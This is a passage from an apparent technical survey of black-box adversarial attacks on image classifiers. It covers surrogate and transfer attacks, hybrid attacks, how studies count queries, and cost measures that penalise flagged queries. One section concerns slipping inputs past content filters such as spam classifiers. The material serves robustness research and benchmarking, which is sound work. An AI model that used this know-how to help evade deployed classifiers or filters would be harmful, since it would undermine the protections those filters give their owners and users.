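SparseEvo was better at the lower limit on CIFAR-10. It was also better in untargeted attacks on a vision transformer with 2,000 queries, where it changed fewer than 0.5% of values on 74.0% of images, compared with 51.5% for RLGPA. With 5,000 queries, RLGPA was better, at 98.0% of images compared with 93.0% for SparseEvo.

RLGPA's network carries what it has learned from one image to the next. When Zhou and colleagues reset it for every image in a targeted CIFAR-10 test, the median number of changed values rose from 24.5 to 122.5. RLGPA's results therefore depend partly on queries made on earlier images, which a per-image query count leaves out.

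However, the learned choices may not be necessary. In the same test, always using the third ordering with a fixed relative group size gave a median of 25.5, which was not significantly different from the network's 24.5. Forming new groups during the attack had a much larger effect. When the groups stayed fixed, the median rose to 128.

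## Surrogate models: saving queries with local work

A surrogate model is a classifier that the attacker runs locally in place of the target model for part of the work. The attacker can compute its gradients and run it any number of times without querying the target. This helps only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

### Why attacks transfer

An input transfers when it is crafted against one model and also fools another. The transfer rate is the share of crafted inputs that transfer. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) note in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, that inputs can transfer between very different architectures as long as both models solve the same task.

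A change that pushes an image across one network's decision boundary often pushes it across another's. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar problems learn to respond to similar patterns.

A surrogate's gradient can save queries even when it is almost perpendicular to the target's. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) compared the gradients of surrogate and target models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found cosine similarities close to zero. But in an image with 150,528 features, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.003 with the target's gradient. If a surrogate's gradient had a similarity of 0.05, then by the square-root rule for random directions, matching it would take 0.05² × 150,528 ≈ 376 directions, or about 750 NES queries, while computing the surrogate's gradient takes none.

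### Crafting the whole input locally

In a pure transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on one or more surrogates and submits the result to the target. An attacker who can't query the target interactively can use a surrogate only in this way.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested it by running PGD on the summed losses of three surrogates. The attacks were targeted, always at a label the model considered very unlikely. The transfer rate was 62.8% on MNIST and 63.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 3.4% on ImageNet, where no single surrogate did better than 0.2%.

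Later methods of crafting adversarial examples transfer much better. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, an ImageNet network, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run longer, though the surrogates included DenseNet-121, a close relative of the target. The attack fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of the improvement. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps while the loss on the surrogates kept rising. The attacker therefore can't tell from the surrogates alone when to stop.

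### Starting from a failed transfer

An input that fails to transfer may still be closer to the target's decision boundary than the original image. A hybrid attack submits the crafted input first and, if it fails, uses it as the starting point for a query-based attack. The perturbation budget still limits the distance from the original image.

The table shows the effect in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. Each query figure is the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of successful attacks.

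| Target model | Query-based attack | Transfer rate | Queries from the original | Queries from the crafted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, much of the saving came from inputs that transferred directly and so took one query. On ImageNet, hardly any inputs transferred directly, so the savings of 32% and 23% came almost entirely from better starting points.

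An attacker can also use surrogates to choose which images to attack first. Images that quickly fool the surrogates tend to transfer more often. Against a robust CIFAR-10 model, an attacker who wanted any 10 successes from 1,000 images needed about 20 queries when starting with the images that fooled the surrogates fastest, and about 101 when taking them in random order.

### Suggesting directions to search

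A surrogate can also guide the search itself. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* didn't try this because the gradients were nearly perpendicular, but other work from the same year showed it could work.

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) modifies the bandit attack, which keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with random directions. It replaces these with gradients from surrogates, choosing a surrogate at random each time and computing its gradient at the current image. To get more variety from a few surrogates, it temporarily switches off random parts of the surrogate before computing the gradient. On InceptionV3, the median number of queries fell from 222 to 96 and the failure rate from 4.2% to 1.1%.

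P-RGF mixes the surrogate's gradient with random noise. Each direction it tries is

√λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v, and λ is between 0 and 1. A higher λ means more trust in the surrogate.

*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduced output diversified sampling (ODS), which samples directions that change the surrogate's output, without aiming directly at misclassification. Random pixel noise, by contrast, may barely affect that output. ODS gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, sums the surrogate's weighted class scores and uses the gradient of the sum as the direction. With 1,000 classes, the directions at any one image span at most 1,000 dimensions, compared with 268,203 input features for InceptionV3.

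With four surrogates, ODS reduced SimBA's average query count on ResNet-50 from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones. ODS also helps when the target returns only labels. In untargeted attacks, it reduced the Boundary Attack's median l2 distance at 10,000 queries from 4.30 to 0.57.

GFCS, the attack in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, combines the two kinds of direction. It tests a step along the surrogate's loss gradient and keeps the step if the target's margin falls. If every surrogate's gradient fails, it tries ODS directions until one helps, then returns to the loss gradient. With a single surrogate and a generous l2 budget (about 12 for VGG-16), it needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16 and 18 on InceptionV3. Without the ODS fallback, its success rate on VGG-16 dropped from 99.9% to 58.6%.

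### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one by submitting inputs to the target and using its outputs as training labels. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, this takes many queries and has worked mainly on very small datasets.

Surrogates can also be trained on answers the attack has already received, which requires no extra queries. The same work periodically retrained its surrogates on the inputs that the query-based attack had submitted as it moved towards the boundary. On MNIST, this reduced the hybrid AutoZOOM attack's average from 282 to 194 queries. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average from 276 to 459 and lowered the transfer rate from 65.6% to 19.7%, possibly because the submitted inputs were near-copies of a few images and so made poor training data for a harder task.

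Copying a model without any suitable data takes far more queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that uses at least 4 million for a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker makes these queries only once, so spread over 10,000 images they would come to 400 per image. Suya and colleagues also suggest that an attacker may need less than a full copy, since the surrogate has to share the target's weaknesses but needn't match its output on every input.

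### The four-surrogate experiment

Tashiro and colleagues also applied ODS to the gradient-estimation method behind P-RGF. They tested this attack, ODS-RGF, on ResNet-50 against the Square Attack, which was then the leading attack that uses only scores. ODS-RGF had four surrogates, while the Square Attack had none. In targeted attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries on average as the Square Attack. They presented attacks with ODS as more query-efficient than the state of the art.

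Suya and colleagues then added surrogates to the Square Attack too. Their Hybrid-Square submits an input crafted on the surrogates and runs the Square Attack only if that input fails.

| Attack | What it uses the surrogates for | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Nothing | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Crafting the first input | 100% | 117 |

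Suya and colleagues describe all three attacks as having access to four surrogates. But the Square Attack has no step that uses a surrogate, and its figure is the same as the one Tashiro and colleagues had reported without surrogates.

The original comparison had changed both the search method and the attacker's resources. Once both sides could use surrogates, a very simple combination needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and succeeded more often. ODS-RGF's lead over the Square Attack therefore didn't show that ODS-RGF was the best way to use surrogates. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* had already found a similar problem in the comparison with P-RGF. On ResNet-50, P-RGF's median fell from 62 queries to 16 when it ran with ODS-RGF's default settings, while ODS-RGF needed 33.

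The experiment covers only targeted l-infinity attacks. Under an l2 budget, ODS-RGF had a much larger lead over the Square Attack, using 1,285 queries to its 11,647, but Suya and colleagues give no hybrid result for that case. ODS-RGF could also start from a transferred input, as in a separate test by Tashiro and colleagues.

### What the figure of 117 leaves out

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on transfer. Let p be the share of crafted inputs that transfer, and suppose the Square Attack still needs 2,317 queries on average for the rest. Then

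average queries = 1 + (1 − p) × 2,317

An average of 117 corresponds to a p of about 95%, so a typical image would take one query. If p were 46%, Hybrid-Square would do no better than ODS-RGF. At the 3.4% that *Hybrid Batch Attacks* measured on ImageNet, Hybrid-Square would average 2,239 queries and save almost no queries. The calculation ignores any gain from a better starting point, and it ignores that images that don't transfer are probably harder to attack than average.

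The query count also leaves out local computation. In separate tests of transfer attacks, Suya and colleagues ran each attack for 30 minutes per batch of five images on one graphics card. One attack did slightly worse than another after 100 steps but better when both ran for the same time, in which it could take twice as many steps.

The query count also excludes the data and computing used to train the surrogates. Researchers can download ImageNet classifiers to use as surrogates, but someone attacking a medical classifier may find nothing comparable.

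Finally, it's unclear how closely the surrogates resembled the target. Suya and colleagues say they followed the set-up of Tashiro and colleagues, whose target was ResNet-50. But Suya and colleagues' appendix lists ResNet-50 among the surrogates for their own attacks. If they used that list here with the same target, the attacker would have had a surrogate with the target's architecture, and perhaps an exact copy of the target.

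### How the saving shrinks

Tashiro and colleagues tested two surrogates separately against ResNet-50. ResNet-34 is a smaller network of the same family, while VGG-19 has an older and different design. The table gives average queries under an l2 budget:

| Attack | No surrogate | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, untargeted | 633 | 211 | 467 |
| ODS-RGF, untargeted | 633 | 133 | 294 |
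| P-RGF, targeted | 3,141 | 2,296 | 3,130 |
| ODS-RGF, targeted | 3,141 | 1,043 | 2,274 |

Switching to VGG-19 reduced P-RGF's saving in untargeted attacks from 67% to 26% and eliminated it in targeted ones.

They also trained surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that weren't in the test. In untargeted attacks, SimBA alone averaged 909 queries. Adding ODS reduced this to 242 with ordinary surrogates and 491 with the surrogates trained on other classes, which kept about 63% of the saving. In targeted attacks, SimBA with ODS and these surrogates averaged 6,925 queries, barely below the 7,114 for SimBA alone, and succeeded slightly less often. The two sets of surrogates also differed in architecture, so the difference in training classes may not explain the whole gap.

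A mismatch in training method can make a surrogate worse than useless. This table shows SimBA's results against an adversarially trained ImageNet network:

| Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 2,824 |
| One ordinary | 80.0% | 4,337 |
| One adversarially trained | 98.0% | 1,066 |
| Both | 98.0% | 1,304 |

Using both ordinary and robust surrogates preserved most of the benefit here, but not in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. There, inputs crafted on three ordinary and two robust surrogates together fooled a robust CIFAR-10 model only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the two robust ones alone. This is probably because crafting on a combined loss favours the models that are easiest to fool. SimBA instead uses one surrogate at a time and drops any step that doesn't help against the target.

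### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) extended the tests to vision transformers. It used a basic attack to craft inputs on four convolutional networks together. The inputs fooled those four at least 99.4% of the time, but fooled a standard vision transformer (ViT) only 32.2% of the time and three newer transformer-based networks 52.6% to 67.5% of the time. The reported average of 66.8% includes the four surrogates, so it overstates transfer.

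Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), seven attacks that crafted inputs on a ViT fooled InceptionV3 on 66.6% to 84.1% of images, but the rates were much lower when the inputs were crafted on InceptionV3 and tested on the ViT. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may therefore do better using a transformer as the surrogate.

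*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that, on average across 32 pairs of models, adversarially trained surrogates produced more transferable inputs than ordinary ones. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* had found the opposite for ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, but its CIFAR-10 attacks aimed for a specific unlikely label, while *Defense That Attacks* measured any loss of accuracy and allowed large perturbations.

The choice of surrogate can also distort comparisons between attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that using a single ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a common practice, can overstate how well attacks transfer. It also explains that transfer can fail when the surrogate is sensitive to too many pixels, because the attack may then rely on pixels that the target smooths out or ignores.

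A target can be vulnerable even if inputs from one surrogate rarely transfer to it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measured average transfer rates of only 7.21% and 19.52% for two attacks when each input came from a single surrogate. But different surrogates worked on different images, and nearly every image was vulnerable to an input from at least one surrogate. For one attack, transfer depended mostly on whether the surrogate and target had exactly the same underlying network, and for the other, on shared pretraining and training data. An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate will work has to try several, and each input submitted to the target is another query.

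## What counts as one query, and what it costs

The programs that produce published query totals don't all count the same thing. A query is one input submitted to the target model and the answer it returns. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) uses essentially this definition. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 102 implementations of white-box attacks, instead counts every forward pass and every backward pass as a query. An attack that runs for 1,000 steps, with one forward and one backward pass per step, makes 1,000 queries by the first definition and 2,000 by the second.

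Even under the first definition, people can count queries differently when a program processes many inputs at once, stores old answers or prepares part of the attack in advance. Their totals for the same attack can differ by a factor of 100. Most of these cases are easier to resolve by considering what the target model would receive from an attacker working on a single image.

### Batches and rounds

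Graphics cards work fastest when they process many inputs together, so most programs submit inputs in batches. To locate the decision boundary along a line, Debenedetti and colleagues ran two batches of 100 points each. They counted queries as if the program had submitted the points one by one and stopped as soon as the label changed. If the label changed at the 37th point of the first batch and the 60th of the second, their method would give 97 queries, while counting batches would give 2 and counting all inputs would give 200.

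The total should count inputs rather than batches, because batch size depends on the graphics card's memory, and a tester could halve the number of batches by buying a card with more memory. Reporting 97 is also fair if the study explains the figure, since the attack could run one point at a time and reach the same result. If an attack needs all 200 answers before its next move, the total must include all 200.

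A batch can also contain different images under attack. Cinà and colleagues wrap the target model in code that keeps a separate count for each image. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient for it. The attack makes no more progress on that image but can continue with the others, and its code doesn't need to be modified.

*STROKE* (2026), an attack that covers parts of an image with small coloured rectangles, allows up to 10,000 "candidate-evaluation rounds". Each round tests one new candidate for every image still under attack. A round with 100 images therefore takes 100 forward passes but only one query per image, so 10,000 rounds are 10,000 queries per image. A round of another attack could take more queries. GreedyPixel tests eight colours for each pixel, and NES used 100 queries per step in the experiments on InceptionV3, so 1,000 rounds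 would take 8,000 queries per image for GreedyPixel and 100,000 for NES. Researchers should convert rounds to inputs per image before comparing attacks.

The STROKE program also keeps testing every image in a batch until it has tried up to 25 candidates for the current rectangle. An image that fools the model on the first candidate may therefore go through 24 more tests, which the recorded count leaves out. On VGG-16, where the lowest reported average is 176 rounds, 24 extra queries would add 14%. Leaving them out is reasonable, because the program would have stopped at once had it attacked that image alone. But the recorded count is for the first version that fooled the model, and the program may replace that version with a later one before the batch finishes.

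### Repeated inputs

Attacks can accidentally submit the same input twice. RayS, for example, measures distances more finely than whole brightness levels. Once it has narrowed the boundary to the gap between two neighbouring levels, it makes two more queries to reach its default precision. A target that accepts only whole levels rounds both to images that the attack has already tested. Over 20 distance measurements, this adds 40 queries that provide no new information if the model is deterministic.

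An attack program that stores the model's answers could look them up instead of submitting the same input again. The query total should include every input the program submits, repeated or not, and exclude answers it looks up. Repeated inputs count because the model's owner has to process them like any others. The same rule works for a model that adds random noise, where a repeat may bring a different answer and so give the attacker new information.

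### Finding a start and checking the result

A label-only attack starts from a misclassified input, and finding that input takes queries. Debenedetti and colleagues varied how many random directions a version of OPT tries at the start and got the best results with 100, which take at least 100 queries to test.

A query count should include the queries used to find a starting point, because leaving them out can reverse a comparison between attacks. Suppose one attack uses 100 queries to find a good starting point and 200 to improve it, while another uses 1 and then 250. The first looks better if the count begins after the starting point is found (200 against 250), but the second uses fewer queries in total (251 against 300). Leaving out the first stage would also mean that researchers could lower an attack's published count by moving work into that stage.

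A smaller question is whether to count the query on the original image. The STROKE program runs each original image through the model to learn its label before setting its counter to zero, so it leaves that query out of the total. One missing query hardly matters in a total of 800, but it halves a total of two. The query belongs to the attack if the attack uses the answer, and to the test if the tester only uses it to exclude images that the model already gets wrong.

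The same distinction determines whether the final check counts as a query. The program in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* confirms each success with one additional forward pass. The attack's total can exclude this pass as long as the attack doesn't use the result. Sometimes the check fails, for example because an image with fractional brightness values stops fooling the model after rounding. If the tester then records a failure, the check was part of the test, but if the program resumes searching, the check was a query and should count.

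### Queries that serve many attacks

A study could leave out the queries that train a surrogate, charge them all to one image or divide them among all the images that the surrogate helps to attack. If training takes S queries and each attack then takes q, the average for N images is

S/N + q

Suppose building the surrogate takes S = 50,000 queries and reduces the queries needed per image from 1,000 to 200. Including S, the average per image is 5,200 queries for 10 images, 700 for 100 and 205 for 10,000. The surrogate reduces the total number of queries if the attack covers at least 63 images.

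Studies should report S and q separately, because the tester chooses N, which is not a property of the attack. With both numbers, readers can work out the average for any number of images. This isn't possible for an attack such as RLGPA, which keeps learning as it moves from one image to the next. A study of such an attack can instead report the total for the whole run and the number of images.

### A defence that runs the model several times

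Some defences make several noisy copies of each input, run the model on all of them and return the most common label. With 100 copies, one submitted input causes 100 forward passes. A program counts this as 1 query if its counter is outside the defence, or 100 if the counter is inside. Under a limit of 2,000 queries, an attack that uses only forward passes could therefore test 2,000 inputs with the counter outside, but only 20 with it inside.

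When a defence makes 100 internal passes to answer one submitted input, the query count should be 1, because the target model is everything between the input and the returned answer, including the defence. Counting each pass would make the defence appear to multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by 100, when it had only increased the computation per answer. A study can report that computation as a separate figure.

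### Counting the work of a white-box attack

A white-box attack makes more progress per step than a black-box attack, but each step takes more computation. Zhong and Liu compared the two kinds by number of steps and found that their white-box attack, sPGD, was far stronger than the black-box attack Sparse-RS on most models when both had fewer than 1,000 steps. Unlike a Sparse-RS step, however, an sPGD step includes a backward pass.

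*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures both sPGD and Sparse-RS in forward-pass units, counting a backward pass as two. An sPGD step uses 3 units and a Sparse-RS step uses 1, so a fair comparison matches 1,000 steps of sPGD with 3,000 steps of Sparse-RS.

Suppose a layer computes 1,000 outputs from 1,000 inputs using a table of weights. The forward pass takes a million multiplications. In training, the backward pass takes twice as many: a million to carry the rates of change back to the layer's inputs and another million to compute them for the weights. An evasion attack doesn't adjust the weights, so if its program skips that second part, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. This makes the equal weighting of the two passes by Cinà and colleagues defensible too.

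The choice can affect how attacks compare. These are average counts from their CIFAR-10 tests. EAD is an attack that favours small l1 changes, and VFGA is a sparse attack that rarely uses the backward pass. Foolbox and ART are software libraries.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total if equal | Total if a backward pass counts as two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 999 | 999 | 1,998 | 2,997 |
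| EAD, Foolbox version | 923 | 923 | 1,846 | 2,769 |
| EAD, ART version | 334 | 1,665 | 1,999 | 3,664 |
| VFGA | 388 | 18 | 406 | 424 |

With equal weights, σ-zero and the ART version of EAD differ by one pass. With a weight of two, EAD's total is 22% higher than σ-zero's. Cinà and colleagues report the two kinds of pass separately, which lets readers apply either weight, and other studies should do the same.

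It is better to compare attacks by passes than by steps because a step or a run can include extra work that the step count misses. The ART version of APGD, an adaptive form of PGD, starts from five random points by default, whereas the original starts from one. In the benchmark, these restarts used up the limit before the program had tried smaller perturbations. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close it comes to the smallest perturbations that any attack found. For l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9% and the ART version about 26%.

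### Computing is not exposure

Forward-pass units measure how much computing an attack takes, not how much of the attack a defender could see. An attacker with the weights can run every pass on a private machine, so the model's owner sees nothing until the finished input arrives.

Against a model that someone else hosts, running Gradient-guided Random Search for 10,000 steps uses 30,000 units of computing but may involve only one submission. Running Sparse-RS for the same number of steps uses only 10,000 units but involves 10,000 submissions, which makes it far easier to notice.

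The two quantities also call for different limits. Eykholt and colleagues cite an influential argument that testers shouldn't restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to a few thousand iterations. This is reasonable for computing power, since attackers can usually buy more. A query limit is different because the model's owner can enforce it.

The units also don't predict running time exactly. On one CIFAR-10 model, Zhong and Liu timed Sparse-RS at 59 minutes and the two versions of sPGD at 42 and 45 minutes, although each sPGD step counts as three times as many units.

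### Flagged queries

A plain count also treats every query as equally risky for the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for classifiers that filter out unwanted content. A sender whose submission is caught may face closer scrutiny or lose access, while a submission that looks harmless usually has no consequences.

They define a flagged query as one that the target model assigns to a class the attacker wants to avoid, whatever the input really shows. A puppy photo that the model wrongly rejects therefore counts as flagged, but an adversarial example that gets through does not. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so in their experiments on it they treated each image's original class as the one to avoid.

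In every label-only attack tested, about half or more of the queries were flagged. HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries to reach a median l2 distance of 10, and 953 of them (54%) were flagged. The share was 51% for OPT, 53% for Sign-OPT and 84% for the Boundary Attack. Under the l-infinity norm, 244 of RayS's 328 queries (74%) were flagged.

Score-based attacks do worse on this measure because an untargeted one typically starts at the original image and stops at its first success, so every query except the last is flagged. A pure transfer attack submits one input, which counts as a flagged query under Debenedetti and colleagues' definition if the transfer fails, although they describe such attacks as making no flagged queries.

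They propose this measure of an attack's cost:

cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query, and c_flagged is a penalty added for each flagged one. The table applies the formula to their two l-infinity attacks, with c₀ = 1 and a target distance of 8/255. The costs are approximate because the counts are medians.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost with no penalty | Cost with a penalty of 100 |
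|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 3,591 | 182,491 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 328 | 24,728 |

RayS has the lower cost either way, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 10.9 to 7.4 because a larger share of its queries are flagged. With a penalty of 100, flagged queries account for at least 98% of both costs, so raising the penalty further would barely change the ratio.

### Any ratio of costs

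Debenedetti and colleagues often simplify the formula by setting the base cost to 0 and the penalty to 1, which means counting only flagged queries. Salmani and colleagues object that cheap queries still cost something. Their version covers any ratio:

total cost = N_source × c* + N_other × 1

N_source is the number of queries the model assigns to the image's original class, N_other is the number of all other queries, and c* is the cost of a query of the first kind divided by the cost of one of the second.

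The two formulas agree if c* = 1 + c_flagged/c₀, so a penalty of 100 with a base cost of 1 corresponds to a c* of 101. For RayS this gives 244 × 101 + 84 = 24,728, as in the table. Confusing the penalty with c* makes little difference when both are large, but it matters when they are small. RayS costs 816 with a penalty of 2, but 572 with a c* of 2.

The formulas can also differ on which queries get the higher cost. For example, an attacker might alter a spam email to get it past a filter with the classes "normal", "spam" and "phishing". If the filter labels an altered version "phishing", Debenedetti and colleagues would count the query as flagged, because the filter still blocks the email. Salmani and colleagues would give it the lower cost, because the label is no longer "spam". The first definition makes more sense for a filter with several unwanted classes. Salmani and colleagues suggest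 giving each class its own cost as a possible extension, which would remove the difference.

Attacks can trade flagged queries for unflagged ones, and Salmani and colleagues cite an attack that makes about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, the hundred flagged queries cost as much as 100,000 unflagged ones. Counting only the flagged queries would then miss about 91% of the total cost.

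### Reporting both counts

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that studies report both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can apply their own costs. They concede that the true cost of a query is hard to estimate and varies between applications. This is a serious objection to publishing a single cost figure, which would depend mostly on a guessed penalty, but a weaker one to publishing the two counts, which require no guess.

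Some attacks can be compared by their query counts alone, without knowing the penalty for a flagged query. RayS makes fewer queries of both kinds than HopSkipJump in the table, so it costs less for every possible penalty. In other cases, the counts show how large the penalty must be to change the order. Suppose attack A makes 1,000 queries, 100 of them flagged, and attack B makes 400, of which 300 are flagged. With a base cost of 1 and a penalty of p, A costs 1,000 + 100p and B costs 400 + 300p. The two costs are equal at p = 3, and A costs less at any higher penalty. A reader who doesn't know the exact penalty may still be confident that it is far more than 3.

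Both formulas assume that each flagged query adds the same cost, which may be unrealistic. If an owner ignores the first nine flagged queries and blocks the sender after the tenth, nearly all the cost comes from the tenth. The formulas also don't account for defenders who look for long runs of similar inputs, and who can learn as much from an unflagged query as from a flagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues say their measure leaves out this kind of monitoring but could be extended to cover it. If a study published its full query log, with the label each input received, others could apply a different cost rule later without rerunning the attack.

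## Comparing attacks under a query limit

Two studies can count queries the same way and still disagree about which attack is better. They may have set the attacks different tasks or treated failed attempts differently when calculating an average.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the queries

Researchers can fix the perturbation budget and report the share of images on which an attack fools the classifier as queries increase, or they can fix the number of queries and report the size of the smallest successful change the attack has found. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues plot success against queries for score-based attacks and distance against queries for label-only ones. The measures differ because score-based attacks usually stay within the perturbation budget throughout, while label-only attacks start outside it.

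Let Dᵢ(q) be the size of the smallest successful change that an attack has found for image i after q queries. For a budget ε and a limit of q queries,

success rate = share of images with Dᵢ(q) ≤ ε

Anyone who has the distance for every image and every query count can work out both kinds of result. Papers usually publish only a mean or a median, which isn't enough. Here are invented distances for two attacks on five images after 1,000 queries:

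| | Distances | Mean | Median | Success, budget 2 | Success, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 | 4.2 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Attack D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 100% |

Attack C has the smaller median and attack D the smaller mean, and which one succeeds more often depends on the budget. The median gives one point on the success curve, because at least half the images are at or below it. From the mean, we can conclude only that at most half the images are at twice the mean or further away.

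Mahmood and Rathbun object that a study which reports only a median distance doesn't show what share of attempts succeed. This is slightly too strong if the median covers every image, because half the attempts then succeed within that distance, but it is right for any other distance budget. If the study leaves out images for which the attack found no starting point, the median shows even less.

A success rate can't be converted into a distance either. The Square Attack, for example, changes the image by the full distance allowed and never tests whether a smaller change would have been enough, so a tester has to rerun it at each distance limit. When Zheng and colleagues ran score-based attacks at a range of limits, none succeeded on more than 31% of images at 1/255. At 32/255, NES reached 79% and all the others reached 100%, so a limit that large can't be used to rank the better attacks.

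Results for one query limit may not hold for another. The Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule scaled to the limit, so the first 1,000 queries of a longer run differ from those of a run limited to 1,000.

Mahmood and Rathbun therefore want studies to state which of three conditions define a success: the model misclassifies the changed input, the attack stays within its query limit, and the change stays within the budget. In their InceptionV3 example, the Square Attack had a success rate of 92.2% with an l2 budget of 5, while a score-based attack called ZO-ADMM had 100% (98% in the survey's own table). ZO-ADMM had no budget to meet, so its higher rate doesn't show that it is the stronger attack. The same survey omits one of these conditions when it lists the Square Attack as having no query limit, although tests of that attack stopped at 10,000 queries.

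### How failures enter an average

Suppose attack A succeeds on 95% of images and attack B on 80%, both with a limit of 10,000 queries. When they succeed, A takes 400 queries on average and B takes 200. There are at least three ways to average these results:

| Average | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 400 | 200 |
| All attempts, with failures counted at the limit | 0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 880 | 0.80 × 200 + 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,160 |
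| Total queries divided by successes | 880 / 0.95 ≈ 926 | 2,160 / 0.80 = 2,700 |

B looks twice as efficient in the first row and much less efficient in the other two.

If the average query count includes only successful attempts, an attack can lower its average by stopping early. Suya and colleagues found that the Square Attack's first query, which is a random pattern, fooled InceptionV3 on about 35% of images. An attack that stopped after that query would average one query per success, the lowest possible, while failing on about 65% of images.

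Counting failures at the limit removes this reward but makes the average depend on the limit. A failed attempt might have succeeded after 10,001 queries, or never. To see how much this matters, suppose A succeeds on 55% of images after 100 queries, on another 30% after 500 and on another 10% after 1,750. B succeeds on 70% after 100 queries and on another 10% after 900. These figures give the averages of 400 and 200 above. With lower limits, the results change:

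| Query limit | Success: A | Success: B | Average, successes only: A | Average, successes only: B | Average, failures at the limit: A | Average, failures at the limit: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85% | 70% | 241 | 100 | 280 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 80% | 241 | 200 | 355 | 360 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 80% | 400 | 200 | 880 | 2,160 |

At a limit of 500 queries, B has the lower average even when failures are counted. At 1,000 the two are almost level, and at 10,000 A's average is far lower. The ranking changes only because each failure adds more to the average when the limit is higher, and B fails more often.

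The median over all images is 100 for both attacks at every limit in the table. Raising the limit doesn't inflate this median, because a failure counts only as a value above it. But it ignores how the attacks do on the harder half of the images, and it doesn't exist if an attack fails on more than half. A median over successes alone describes a different part of the test set for each attack, because it is the number of queries by which A has fooled 47.5% of all images and B has fooled 40%.

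Another option is to compare the attacks only on images both can solve. Suppose A solves every image B does, and the images B can't solve are the ones that take A longest. On the shared 80%, A then averages 225 queries and B averages 200. Most of the gap between 400 and 200 came from the harder images only A could solve. This method compares speed fairly but leaves out A's extra successes, so the success rates have to be reported too.

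A curve of success against queries avoids having to choose. If S(q) is the share of images an attack has fooled after q queries and L is the limit, the average with failures counted at the limit is

(1 − S(0)) + (1 − S(1)) + … + (1 − S(L − 1))

The average number of queries is the area above the curve up to the limit L, because every image that is still correctly classified after q queries uses one more. The curve's height at L is the success rate, and the curve crosses 50% at the median number of queries over all images. Readers who have the curve can calculate all three for any lower limit, provided the attack's settings don't depend on the limit.

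### STROKE and IMPACT

A comparison from October 2026 shows the same reversal. *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that chooses the number, shape, position and content of several patches together. *STROKE* compares this attack with its own, which adds rectangles to an image and then replaces them one at a time. The table shows untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a nominal 2% of the image covered. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that both averages count each failed attack as using the full query limit.

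| Query limit | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | STROKE | 96.8% | 700 | 558 |
| 5,000 | IMPACT | 94.2% | 676 | 410 |
| 10,000 | STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 646 |
| 10,000 | IMPACT | 96.4% | 1,044 | 710 |

IMPACT has the lower average query count with a limit of 5,000, and STROKE has the lower average with a limit of 10,000. IMPACT fails more often but uses fewer queries when it succeeds. This outweighs its extra failures at the lower limit but not at the higher one, where each failure counts as twice as many queries.

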